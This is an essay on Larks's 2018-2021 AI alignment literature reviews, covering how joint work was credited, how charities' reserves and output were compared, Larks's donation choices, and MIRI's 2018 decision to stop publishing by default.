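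The reviews describe a single line of work at Ought. In 2018 it built a web application for its question-splitting experiments, which tested Christiano's amplification idea. In 2019 it moved from producing answers by splitting questions to evaluating existing answers. By 2021 its product was Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. One of Ought's founders wrote in a comment on that year's edition that Elicit continued the earlier experiments, with models doing some of the tasks people had done.

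The 2018 edition included two important pieces from AI Impacts, both by Katja Grace. She examined 11 arguments that AGI would bring a sudden jump in progress and found them generally unconvincing. She also gave a 30% chance that hardware able to match a human brain at the cost of a human worker already existed. In 2019 Grace told Larks that most of the year's work was still unpublished, and in 2020 someone from AI Impacts told readers that its own review was more complete than Larks's list. The published entries are therefore a poor guide to how much work the group did.

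### Who got credit for joint work

In 2021 Larks explained that he summarised a joint paper only in the section on its first author's organisation. This avoids repetition, but anyone who counts summaries will credit the whole paper to that organisation. Riedel and Deibel tried to prevent this by dividing the credit.

The 2018 paper on Atari games shows the difficulty. Borja Ibarz and five others trained agents using both human demonstrations and people's choices between examples of behaviour. Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, but Irving and Amodei were at OpenAI. Larks listed the paper under DeepMind and, unusually, did not mention OpenAI in the summary. A reader could easily take it for DeepMind's work alone, when it was a collaboration between two supposed rivals on a method both wanted to develop.

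Carey's "Interpreting AI Compute Trends" was the opposite case. Larks listed it under AI Impacts, which had published it as a guest post, rather than under Carey's employer, FHI, though he noted that Carey worked there. Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI had described the growth in spending on computing, and Carey asked how long it could last. He concluded that the cost would force it to slow within about 3.5 to 10 years. OpenAI, FHI and AI Impacts all deserve some credit, and AI Impacts probably did the least of the research.

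Larks did not apply the first-author rule consistently in the earlier editions. Evans, who worked at FHI, was the first author of "Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments", a study of whether machines can predict what people will conclude after thinking for longer. Larks placed it under Ought and mentioned FHI. He did the same in 2019 with a list of amplification projects that Evans led. In contrast, he put the 26-author report on malicious uses of AI under FHI, with credit to OpenAI and CSER.

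The lead-author approach can also give an organisation a misleading count of zero. In 2019 Larks said that FRI researchers had led no work directly relevant to alignment, after four papers the year before. But they had helped write "The Evidentialist's Wager", a paper on how to act when unsure which theory of rational choice is right. Larks reviewed it under the Global Priorities Institute.

The notes about co-authors are sometimes unreliable. In his source list, Larks names Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a contributor to the value learning sequence, but his summary mentions only FHI's contributors. He also credited Open Philanthropy with a role in Lin and colleagues' paper on truthfulness until a reader told him he meant OpenAI.

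The strangest case is "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory", a 2019 post by William MacAskill about a theory of choice developed at MIRI. Demski had only replied to the post, but Larks listed him as a co-author because MacAskill had acknowledged him and his comments were so detailed. Larks then added his stock sentence that MIRI researchers were named authors. He explained what he had done, but anyone who copied only the names and affiliations into a database would wrongly record the post as a collaboration.

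Organisations that supported research without authoring it were even easier to miss. BERI helped university groups by, for example, hiring engineers and assistants. In 2019 Larks listed some papers BERI had supported, but warned that he had probably overlooked others because authors tended not to mention it on the first page.

### When researchers changed employer

Michael Cohen's work appears in three places over the four editions. In 2018 Larks reviewed his design for a safe AGI under the Australian National University (ANU), where Cohen wrote it with Badri Vellambi and Hutter. The system answers questions from inside a sealed box and gets no reward after anyone opens the box, so it has no incentive to influence what happens outside. The 2019 edition listed a later version under "Other Research", with almost the same description.

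In 2020 Cohen and Hutter had two papers in FHI's section. They showed that an agent certain to eventually find the best strategy must try everything, including any fatal mistakes, and then designed a more cautious agent that defers to a human mentor. Cohen's 2021 paper, also listed under FHI, describes a system that imitates a person and asks for help when unsure. The work is one fairly continuous research programme, but sorting it by organisation makes it look as if ANU dropped the subject and FHI took it up.

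Everitt's move from ANU to DeepMind had a larger effect. He was among the ANU researchers whose output Larks praised in 2018, though by then he had joined DeepMind. Larks's 2019 review had no ANU section, and Everitt was first author of three of the six works it summarised under DeepMind. DeepMind had gained a researcher with an established interest in how agents corrupt their rewards, rather than suddenly discovering the topic itself.

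By 2021, two of the best-known safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had each moved to the other organisation. Irving, first author of OpenAI's debate paper, was at DeepMind, and Leike, first author of DeepMind's reward-modelling agenda, was at OpenAI. Crediting each idea to its main author's later employer would therefore misattribute both.

The 2018 amplification paper is an even better example. The 2018 edition correctly credits it to OpenAI, but none of its three authors stayed there. Each later helped found one of the new groups of 2021: the Alignment Research Center (Christiano), Anthropic (Amodei) and Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley (Shlegeris).

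An organisation's count can also change when a whole team leaves. Larks summarised 9 works in FHI's section in 2018, 8 in 2019, 23 in 2020 and 7 in 2021. Part of the 2021 drop came from the departure of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left FHI that year so that Dafoe could take a job at DeepMind and the centre could be more independent of Oxford. Larks gave the centre its own section, with 8 summaries. Adding those to FHI's 7 gives 15, still well below the 2020 figure. FHI also had a hiring freeze, but the size of the drop depends partly on how much Larks chose to read.

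A researcher without a clear employer could be left out of the reviews altogether. Larks listed Vanessa Kosoy's work under "Other Research" in 2018 and under MIRI in 2019. A reader of the 2021 edition asked why he had not mentioned infra-Bayesianism in either 2020 or 2021. This is Kosoy's theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly right. Larks replied that on reflection the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and that he might add it. MIRI had named infra-Bayesianism as some of its most interesting public work of 2020.

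### Did research move into company laboratories?

The reviews provide little evidence of a shift towards companies between 2018 and 2019. In 2018 Larks summarised 36 works in the sections on MIRI, CHAI, FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind, 13 of them (36%) under OpenAI or DeepMind. In 2019 those two companies had 10 of 26 (38%). Google Brain had three summaries in 2018 and no section in 2019, so including it would turn this small rise into a small fall.

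OpenAI is also hard to classify. Larks called it a charity in 2018, before it added a for-profit company. If OpenAI counts as a non-profit in the first year and a company in the second, the companies' share rises from 22% to 38%. Most of that increase comes from the change in OpenAI's legal structure, not from researchers leaving universities.

There is better evidence that institutes and companies were working together more. Larks identified an OpenAI or DeepMind co-author on 1 of the 9 works he summarised under FHI in 2018, none in 2019, 5 of 23 in 2020 and 4 of 7 in 2021. However, three of the later papers were by Cohen and Hutter, and Hutter had previously counted as an ANU researcher. The numbers are also small, and Larks sometimes left out co-authors' employers. The increase was probably still real, because the remaining papers involved several different people.

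The moves by Everitt and Dafoe also suggest that companies were attracting people from universities, but Christiano left OpenAI for a non-profit. A historian would need the number of researchers at each group every year to show an overall trend, and the reviews rarely give this.

The reviews also cannot show how much safety work companies did in private. OpenAI had warned in its Charter that it would publish less, so a shorter list of its work could mean less research or more secrecy. In 2018 and 2019 Larks gave no budgets for the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind, so his figures cannot be used to compare their resources with those of MIRI or CHAI.

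The new groups of 2021 are the hardest to judge. Larks had said in earlier editions that his reliance on past output would disadvantage young organisations, and Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were less than a year old when the period covered by his 2021 edition ended on 30 November. He still included Anthropic, which he described as a for-profit startup in Berkeley. Readers told him that it was in San Francisco and was a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

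Timing also kept an Anthropic paper out of the same edition. Larks wondered in the review whether researchers who had learned to interpret individual neurons in image-recognition systems could do the same with language models. One of them replied in the comments that they had released their first paper on language models the day before. They could not quite interpret single neurons, but they could explain the function of some attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The paper had come out about three weeks after Larks's cut-off.

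## How research was judged and set against its cost

To compare organisations' research with their budgets, Larks had to decide which research was worth paying for. He explained his standards in a long section on method but never turned them into a score. At the end of the 2018 edition, he admitted that he had once again failed to reduce choosing a charity to a science and had weighed output against resources subjectively.

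### What Larks counted as good research

Larks called his theory of how the field would succeed the "research flywheel". Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people who enjoy hard puzzles. Solving some of these problems gives the field prestige and attracts more people, who find more problems. A good technical paper is therefore valuable both for the progress it makes and for the researchers it attracts.

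He had much less faith in politics. Governments usually take advice from outside experts on technical policy, so he expected no useful policy until the leading machine learning researchers agreed there was a problem. Campaigning for regulation before then might turn those researchers against safety work altogether, and he compared this to the quarrels over climate change and genetically modified food. The only scientists he could think of who were fairly happy with strict safety rules worked in nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists. He concluded that taking AI policy to the general public probably did more harm than good.

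Larks also gave less weight to strategy papers, which discuss how people should prepare for advanced AI. He had found them helpful in earlier years, but by 2018 few changed his mind. By 2020 he suspected that people in the field would write them whether or not donors paid. He made an exception for papers that compared technical approaches.

Larks was harshest about algorithmic bias. In 2018 he wrote that most discussion of it came from people who were annoyed that AI systems learned from data instead of adopting those people's moral views. One reader objected that this treated bias as no problem. Another replied that large companies and the media already gave it plenty of attention, so effective altruists had little to add. The first reader agreed that it need not be a priority for effective altruists but maintained that the problem was real. In later editions Larks called these concerns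 "essentially political" but acknowledged that they had some connection to teaching machines human values. His reviews are no guide to the quality of research on bias, because he had mostly ruled it out before reading it.

Larks judged organisations by their track records, even though this put new ones at a disadvantage. He thought that people who knew a new group well should fund it first, as a startup raises money from a few investors before it sells shares to the public. By 2020 he was also criticising funders who looked mainly for a brilliant person who "gets it". He worried that they would give too much to persuasive talkers and to their own friends.

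He believed that the field's growing respectability had attracted a lot of poor work. He said that many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at stopping them. But he also said he had met people he respected who admired work he thought worthless, and others who persuaded him that work he had admired was very bad. He usually discovered these disagreements by chance. If well-informed readers disagreed this much, one reader's verdict is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

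In 2020 he also pointed out that, as a non-expert, he found papers written mostly in prose much easier to assess than technical ones. He thought the technical papers were much more valuable, however, and most wanted to fund that kind of work.

### The standards in use

In 2018 Larks ended his summaries of seven papers by calling each "an excellent paper". Two came from FHI, two from OpenAI, one from DeepMind and one from GPI. The seventh was the Moral Machine experiment, which had no connection to any of the charities.

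OpenAI's debate proposal was one of the seven. Larks called it very clever and compared it to a trial in which two brilliant legal teams argue before a simple but trustworthy jury. Each team does best by being honest if exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The whole proposal depends on this condition, but Larks did not ask how likely it was to hold.

He also called Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on deducing preferences excellent, though he thought its basic point "quite trivial". He had not realised how much trouble the point caused for systems that learn goals from behaviour, and he thought it was good to have important things written down. He was more impressed by the proof that preferring simple explanations would not solve the problem.

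In a GPI paper that was not about AI, Andreas Mogensen argued that donors should be cautious about what happens to the world, not about whether their own gift has an effect. Preventing human extinction is then like buying insurance, and cautious people should want more of it. Some people think the opposite, that a cautious donor should avoid trying to prevent extinction because any one donation will probably make no difference. Larks wrote that Mogensen's argument now seemed totally obvious but that he had never heard anyone make it until two months earlier, which he took as a sign of real progress.

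Larks's review of the report on malicious uses of AI shows how he treated competent work that did not fit his theory. He thought the report introduced a wide range of threats well but hardly dealt with human extinction. He expected its main benefit to be credibility for later work, and he gave it less weight because he doubted that politicians could help. He still recommended it to readers who worried about criminals or hostile states using AI. Readers who disagreed with him about politics could therefore adjust his verdict.

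Smitha Milli and colleagues at CHAI showed that it is easier to copy an AI model by asking how its output would change with each input than by asking only for the output. They presented this as a result about companies that have to explain their models' decisions. Larks did not think that very important, but he was interested in a use they had not emphasised. The same method might let a machine learn a person's values from fewer questions. Instead of repeatedly asking someone whether they would pull a lever, the machine could ask what would make them more likely to pull it.

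Larks also expected more from some authors than from others. He wrote that Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on technologies that could destroy civilisation by default, did not add much "given its origin". He might have rated the same paper higher if an unknown author had written it.

Larks's donations depended on money as well as on research. That year he decided to give to CHAI and GCRI, although none of the seven excellent papers came from either organisation. He did call Shah's newsletter, which he listed under CHAI, an excellent project.

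### Comparing output with money

Comparing an organisation's output for the year with its budget gives a rough idea of its average cost-effectiveness, but a donor needs to know what the organisation would do with the next donation. A small group may produce a lot for its money because its founder is unusually productive, and then do less well with new staff. Larks raised this possibility for both GCRI and AI Impacts.

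Other funders made the effect of a gift even harder to predict. Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its grants to about half of what a charity needed, and some charities presented this to small donors as a kind of matching offer. Larks thought the policy was bad because at best charities had to spend money finding other donors, and at worst good projects went unfunded.

To estimate how urgently a group needed money, Larks calculated how many years it could keep going. In 2018 he used this formula:

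reserves = (cash and grants) / (2019 budget − committed annual funding)

The result is in years. Committed annual funding is money that other donors have already promised for each year, so the organisation does not have to draw that amount from its reserves. Larks gave no figure for it in the entries on AI Impacts and GCRI, so the calculations below assume it was zero.

| Organisation | Money available | Annual budget used | Reserves |
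|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About $400,000 | $360,000, planned for 2019 | 1.1 years |
| AI Impacts | About $400,000 | $90,000, spent in 2018 | 4.4 years |
| GCRI | About $280,000 | $500,000, target | 0.56 years |
| GCRI | About $280,000 | $140,000, spent in 2018 | 2 years |

The choice of budget changes the estimate of how long a group's money would last by a factor of about four. GCRI had less than seven months of money left at its target budget, but two years at its existing one. Both groups wanted to grow, and an ambitious plan makes any charity look short of money. For AI Impacts, the plan was the better guide. The 2020 edition put the group's 2019 spending at $315,000, much closer to the planned $360,000 than to the previous year's $90,000.

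The date of the figures also matters, because every charity can be expected to look better funded as December goes on. GCRI had just received a donation of $250,000, without which it would have had only about $30,000, or around three weeks' funding at the target budget. Larks wondered whether it was fair to count this gift when some other organisations had given him their figures earlier.

If the assumption about committed funding is wrong, the estimated reserves are too low. If someone had already promised AI Impacts $100,000 a year, the planned budget left to cover would fall to $260,000, and $400,000 would last about 1.5 years instead of 1.1. An analyst could also count the same grant twice, since the top of the formula includes grants. A charity with $1 million in cash, a budget of $1 million and a two-year grant of $500,000 a year has enough for two years. If the analyst adds the grant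 to the cash and also subtracts it from the budget, the result is four years. By 2020 Larks had dropped committed funding from the formula and divided cash and grants by the next year's budget, so figures from the early and late editions are not strictly comparable.

The table below gives the organisations' finances as reported in the 2018 edition. Most figures are approximate, and Larks warned readers to treat his comparison of reserves as "suggestive only", because some organisations had been much more open with him than others.

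| Organisation | Budget for 2019 | Reserves | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.8 million | 1.5 years | MIRI's own estimate; excludes a possible office purchase |
| CHAI | $3 million | 2 years | Includes promised grants not yet paid |
| GPI | $1.5 million | Not given | Had to fund each researcher's whole contract in advance |
| CSER | $1 million a year | 1.25 years | From "very rough numbers" |
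| Ought | $1 million | 0.5 years | Had applied for another Open Philanthropy grant |
| Effective Altruism Foundation / FRI | $925,000 | 1.5 years | From its own blog post |
| GCRI | $500,000 target | 0.56 years, by the calculation above | Spent $140,000 in 2018 |
| AI Impacts | $360,000 | Just over 1 year | Spent $90,000 in 2018 |
| FHI | Not given | Not given | $13.4 million from Open Philanthropy over three years |
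| OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain, ANU | Not given | Not given | Larks thought small donations would make little difference |

GPI's finances are especially hard to compare with those of the other groups because Oxford required it to have the money for a researcher's entire contract, usually four or five years, before hiring them. A large balance at GPI might already be set aside for salaries, whereas a group with part-time staff could make a small balance last by cutting hours.

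### How much should a charity keep in reserve?

In 2018 Larks did not accept that a charity needed more money just because it wanted more than a year's reserves. He argued that money in the bank could be paying for research elsewhere, and that a charity with large reserves can ignore donors because it doesn't need to convince them. He even welcomed the effect on very cautious charities. A charity that wants larger reserves than its donors do may cut its work to make its money last. Donors then decide that it needs even less, and eventually the money goes to groups that spend it faster.

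One reader replied that a charity that raises most of its money once a year and keeps twelve months' reserves will be close to bankruptcy every year. Eighteen months' reserves would give it at least six months to recover from a bad fundraising season. Larks answered that he asked for figures at the start of December, when the main giving season began. A charity with a year's money at that point could raise nothing and still survive until the next December, when donors could rescue it. But he conceded that this was unfair, because it left other December donors to provide the money first. He agreed that eighteen months was more reasonable and used that figure in the later editions.

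This correction would have made a difference in 2018. With a one-year threshold, only Ought and GCRI were clearly short of money. With eighteen months, AI Impacts and CSER were short too, and MIRI and FRI were borderline.

### The 2018 decision

The hidden conclusion to the 2018 edition begins with MIRI. Larks had donated to it for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. He said he could not do so in good faith now that it kept most of its results private. He added that it already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other group, except perhaps FHI.

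He gave to CHAI because he was impressed by the quality and quantity of its research and thought it could use extra money better than FHI could. OpenAI, DeepMind and the Australian National University had all done good work, but he did not think relatively small donors could meaningfully support them. He liked GPI's plans and FHI's research, but both were expensive to support because whole contracts had to be paid for in advance.

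His other choice was GCRI, which he compared with CSER. Both worked on several kinds of catastrophe and mostly wrote strategy papers. Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less than CSER overall, even though it had spent far less. A count of the works he summarised supports him. There were nine under GCRI, which had spent $140,000, or about $16,000 per work, and eight under CSER, which had a budget of about $1 million, or $125,000 per work. Adding the fourteen publications that CSER's director listed in the comments lowers CSER's figure to about $45,000, still almost three times GCRI's.

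But the count is biased in GCRI's favour. Only one of its researchers, Seth Baum, worked full time in 2018, and many of his co-authors had jobs elsewhere. The paper on the long-term future of civilisation had fourteen authors, most of whom GCRI was not paying. CSER also did work that Larks's method could not measure. It wrote briefings for the House of Lords and helped students set up a parliamentary group on future generations, following a recommendation in one of their papers.

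CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, raised a different problem, the delay between hiring researchers and publishing their work. CSER's first postdoctoral researcher had started in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. They finished their first papers during 2017 and sent most of them to journals, which took more time. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also spent much of 2016 and 2017 helping to set up another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He therefore considered the 2018 output a better sign of what CSER could do, and he expected more in 2019. Larks had already suggested that such delays might explain CSER's poor results in earlier years. They are a serious problem for any comparison of one year's papers with the same year's budget, and they affect groups that publish in journals more than computer scientists who post their papers online at once. In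 2020 Larks wrote that he had been quite harsh on CSER in the past, and that its productivity and focus had improved significantly.

Larks's choice of GCRI fits the figures on reserves, but several of his other decisions do not. CHAI had the longest reserves in the table, but he gave to it. He counted MIRI's reserves against it and described FRI as adequately funded, although each had reserves six months shorter than CHAI's. Ought had the shortest reserves of any group for which he gave a figure. He thought it a very valuable project and was torn about donating, but decided it needed money slightly less than some others. His opinion of the research, and of who else might fund it, evidently mattered more than the formula.

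He decided against donating to AI Impacts because it would have to hire new people to grow, which he thought much riskier than GCRI's plan to make its part-time staff full time. AI Impacts also already had enough money to try expanding. He said he might well donate the following year if the expansion worked.

Larks also planned to give money to individual researchers who had already done useful work, without requiring them to apply or promise anything. He thought this would be better than paying in advance for research that might never appear.

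### From choosing charities to choosing a fund

Larks later shifted his donations away from organisations and towards the Long-Term Future Fund, one of four funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, set up so that donors could leave their decisions to specialists. In 2018 he was sceptical of the fund because it had made hardly any grants and he doubted that new managers would solve the problem. He also decided against giving through the Future of Life Institute because he preferred to evaluate donations himself. But in 2020 he wrote that he would be giving to the Long-Term Future Fund "again", so he probably first gave to it in 2019.

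In 2020 Larks planned a significant donation to CHAI, which he thought could make better use of extra money than any other group doing first-class technical research, though he was a little worried that Shah was leaving. He also expected to give to BERI, which helped university researchers in a way that did not let their universities divert the money. He again gave nothing to MIRI. He thought its staff were good and its few publications strong, but he could not support a large organisation for years without more evidence.

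Larks's third choice was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had granted about $1.5 million that year, around two-thirds of it for AI-related work. He liked its support for individuals and small projects that ordinary donors could not find. He was disappointed that more than a third of the money had gone to major organisations, which donors could assess for themselves, and he compared this to a mild tax. One reader replied that he would not mind his money going to an established group that could make the best use of it, as long as a good share still went to projects he would never have heard of.

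In 2021 Larks named only the fund as a recipient. He wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others did not tell him enough to evaluate them. The fund's public reports had also been weak, but what it told him privately was adequate. He wanted it to have enough money for skilled researchers to make a career out of its grants. BERI would probably have been his second choice. Because of his conflicts of interest, he told readers not to treat any of this as a recommendation.

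Larks had some support from the organisations themselves. That year he asked each one he contacted which other group it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily. He admitted that the question favoured well-known groups and that some respondents might hope for a grant from the fund, but he thought most had answered honestly.

By 2021 Larks, who wrote the most detailed guide to alignment charities, was leaving the choice of recipients to other people, partly because the field had succeeded in attracting money. He had already said in 2018 that its growth in funding and researchers made individual donors' decisions harder, and by 2021 much of the research he most admired was done at companies that did not need their donations.

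### Depth, growth and location

Alex Flint made a more basic objection to the 2020 edition in *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He most wanted to fund technical work with what he called depth, meaning that it really improves people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He suspected that the papers in the review varied enormously in depth, and he had no idea how to tell quickly which had it. Even with several years' hindsight, he found it extremely hard to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward. Flint thought Larks was right not to simply count papers, but that Larks's conclusions still depended on being able to tell which research moves the field forward.

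This objection applies to every verdict in the series. Larks had a few weeks or months to decide whether a paper mattered, and sometimes did not follow its mathematics. He could tell whether an idea was new to him and whether a paper explained it clearly, but novelty and clarity are different from depth.

Flint also thought the research flywheel was "completely wrong". He compared the field to a large company or a large body of code. As either grows, people have more distractions and find it harder to do important work. A bigger field could still do such work, but he thought most ways of growing would make the field worse. A commenter, Linda, replied that a research field is not much like a single company, since researchers can ignore each other. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work. In her experience, the main obstacle to deep work for academics was the pressure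 to keep publishing.

Flint and Linda agreed on more than they first seemed to. Flint said he was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to work on AI safety. He objected to using prestige to attract people, because some of them would not care about the problem and people who did care might start chasing prestige too. Linda also worried about attracting people who did not care, but she thought that the field needed to be respectable and that some sincere people would not join until it was.

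Flint was more sympathetic to Larks's view of strategy papers. He agreed that he rarely learned much from them, though he thought some of the early ones by Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been extremely useful. He was also troubled that, twenty years after MIRI's founding, nobody had found a reliable way to turn more money into a solution. If more money cannot produce deeper research, an organisation's output per dollar is a poor guide to what a donation will achieve.

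A smaller dispute in 2021 concerned the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the organisations were based. Larks called the area extremely expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional, and he thought funders were biased towards it, so he mildly preferred groups elsewhere. One reader thought he should look at results instead of relying on general arguments. The reader argued that the Bay Area and London had similar organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the former and DeepMind in the latter, and that enough people had worked in both places for a comparison to be useful. The reader added that no other region came close to the Bay Area's record of producing technology companies.

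Larks replied that there were too few organisations and the data were too messy. He also argued that once he had read an organisation's research, such as CHAI's, knowing its location added very little. The reader mostly agreed, but asked whether five years of reviews had changed what Larks expected of a new group in the Bay Area. Larks thought, without having checked, that he had given to more organisations in the area than outside it. His preference probably had little effect on his donations, and CHAI, which he chose in both 2018 and 2020, is in Berkeley.

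### Did the reviews affect donations?

Some evidence suggests that readers used the reviews to decide where to give. After the 2020 edition, one reader wrote that it had moved him further towards donating to the Long-Term Future Fund. Another had used it to assess several organisations quickly when a donation-matching campaign began. A third asked for a 2022 edition, because newer overviews of the field were less helpful to someone deciding where to give. None said how much they gave, and the first was already leaning towards the fund.

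Larks himself knew little more than this. In 2020 and 2021 he asked readers to tell him, and the charities, if the review had influenced their donations.

The requests and corrections from Ought, CSER and BERI suggest that the organisations thought donors were paying attention. When Larks removed the section on BERI, he also withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. But charities often care about their reputation for other reasons, such as recruitment and relations with large funders.

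The clearest example in the 2018 edition of a donor affecting an organisation involves Adam Gleave and GCRI. Gleave had won the 2017 donor lottery, in which people pool their money and one winner decides where all of it goes. He gave some to GCRI and some to AI Impacts, and published his reasons. He advised GCRI to produce less and concentrate on quality, and GCRI told Larks it had made changes in response. Larks linked to Gleave's reasoning in the entries on both organisations, so Gleave may have influenced Larks's opinion of GCRI.

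The reviews probably had little effect on the field's total income. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy alone spent about $19 million on AI in 2020, and it had its own staff to choose grants. The reviews could have mattered more to a group like GCRI, since a few $10,000 donations would have been a noticeable part of its 2018 spending. To find out, a historian would need the charities' records of individual gifts and the donors' reasons for making them. A rise in donations after each edition would not show that the reviews caused it, because Larks published in December, when many people give anyway.

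## Organisations' own reports and MIRI's unpublished research

Larks could read an organisation's papers, but he usually had to ask about everything else. The organisations' own reports fill many of these gaps, because staff knew who had joined or left, what they planned to do next, and which projects had stalled and why. However, the organisations often wrote these reports in the last weeks of the year, when many donors decide where to give, so they had good reason to make the year sound successful.

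MIRI hardly separated reporting from fundraising. MIRI (2017) combined its strategy update and its appeal for money in a single post. On 22 November 2018, it announced a major change in its research policy. MIRI (2018) opened its fundraiser four days later, the day before Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charitable donations. It told subscribers about both in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Two days into the fundraiser, MIRI added a link to its review of 2017, almost eleven months after that year had ended.

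### GCRI's account of 2018

GCRI's *2018 Annual Report*, originally titled "Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising", was also partly a fundraising appeal, in which GCRI asked for $1.5 million. A longer post on the year's accomplishments makes a useful comparison with Larks's entry.

GCRI counted six research papers for 2018, but Larks summarised nine works. Of the other three, GCRI's post put a short paper on resilience to catastrophe under outreach and a paper on nanotechnology under mentoring, because Baum had written the second with a former junior associate. GCRI did not count the third, on experts' disagreements about AI, among the year's papers.

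GCRI also explained that it had largely written its two nuclear war papers before 2018, with money from another foundation, and had only polished and published them that year. Counting six works, as GCRI did, raises its cost per work from about $16,000 to about $23,000, and also leaving out the nuclear papers raises it to $35,000. GCRI still looks cheaper than CSER, whose lowest figure was about $45,000, but the gap is much smaller than Larks's entry suggests.

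The two accounts differ even more on how GCRI spent its time. GCRI said its major focus in 2018 had been outreach to decision-makers, especially discussions with senior congressional staff about AI and national security. Larks, who focused on papers, did not mention this work in his entry. GCRI believed it had a "tangible impact" on the policy debate, but much of the outreach took place in private conversations that GCRI could not describe publicly, so outsiders had no way to check the claim.

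GCRI also reported several things that Larks's entry omits. Baum had spent a significant part of the year on military uses of AI, and Tony Barrett had spent most of his GCRI hours on a study of expert opinion, but neither project had yet produced a paper. Barrett's study had taken so long that GCRI was reconsidering when such detailed analysis was worth the effort. GCRI had also removed all its associates and its deputy director from its outdated list of affiliates.

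The influence of fundraising is clearest in GCRI's explanations. GCRI called the year productive "relative to our current rate of funding" and repeatedly said that it could do much more with more money. This may well have been true, since Larks also thought GCRI was shorter of money than most groups, but it was also the claim GCRI needed to make when appealing for donations. GCRI did not mention Larks's worry that it might become less productive as it grew.

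### MIRI's account of 2018

MIRI published *2018 in Review* (2019) in late May, well outside the giving season, and was less optimistic in it than in its fundraising appeal. In November 2018, MIRI had hired two of the ten researchers it hoped to add by the end of 2019 and still called ten "doable (though ambitious)". By May it had hired three and thought six to eight most likely. It had six more months of evidence by then, so fundraising may not explain the difference. Even so, a historian who used only the appeal would overstate how fast MIRI expected to grow.

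Announcements of forthcoming papers are also risky evidence. In the appeal, MIRI described several of its recent public results as "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. One came out in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization". The other, by Soares, was about how an agent can trust the successors it builds. MIRI was still calling it forthcoming in May 2019.

MIRI also did something that made its own report easier to check. In March 2018 it posted *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), in which Scott Garrabrant predicted how much progress it would make in five areas. MIRI later published his assessment of the results, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest:

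| Research area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent models a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent delegates safely to a successor | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop parts of a system working against the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other work | 2 | 2 |

No area did better than Garrabrant had predicted. An organisation that cared only about impressing donors would probably not have published these scores. But the scores covered only public research, and MIRI warned against using them to judge its overall progress. More of its work had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI made no public predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose. Its secrecy therefore deprived outsiders of one of the few ways to compare its results with its plans.

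### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it deliberately chose to release them, which it would usually do only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. The post appeared under Soares's name, but several staff members wrote parts of it.

The policy mainly affected research that MIRI had started in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a process that makes many small adjustments to a program to improve its performance. MIRI expected powerful systems built this way to be too hard to understand, and wanted to find a different foundation that would make a system's reasoning transparent from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, but Soares kept the technical details private.

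Soares called the aim of all this "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old he had been confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned the concepts mathematicians had developed for such questions. He thought AI researchers were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

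His most important reason for secrecy was that a better understanding of AI could help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for an answer, which makes errors easier to control but does not make computers faster, so MIRI should share discoveries of that kind widely. Probability theory, however, eventually became central to machine learning, and publishing discoveries like it might do harm. It could take years to find out which kind MIRI had made.

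Soares also argued that the prospect of publication was already interfering with research. Some people at MIRI avoided promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This is plausible, but the evidence came from the researchers' own impressions.

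His other reasons were more practical. Explaining half-finished ideas took time, and few outsiders found them useful. Soares compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. MIRI could also publish a result later or share it only with groups it trusted, but it could not take back what it had released.

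Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and to get advice from people outside the organisation, and it would do less to help others working on the same problems. It would also have more trouble raising money, because donors could not tell whether its work was worth supporting. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it was less short of money. Overall, he thought secrecy would still speed up MIRI's research considerably.

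### Paying for research that nobody can read

Less than a month later, Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. He summarised four of these, including "Embedded Agency", and attributed the lack of publications to the new policy.

MIRI announced the policy only in late November, so it can explain the whole year only if MIRI was already holding work back. It probably was, since the new research began in 2017. But MIRI also listed about 30 pieces of public research from 2018, most of them short posts on narrow mathematical questions, and called the collection interesting but not groundbreaking. "Essentially nothing" is a fair summary only if one gives little weight to such posts.

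One of these was Stuart Armstrong's post on why the simplest explanation of an irrational person's behaviour does not reveal their preferences. Armstrong was both a MIRI research associate and an FHI researcher, and Larks had credited this result to FHI.

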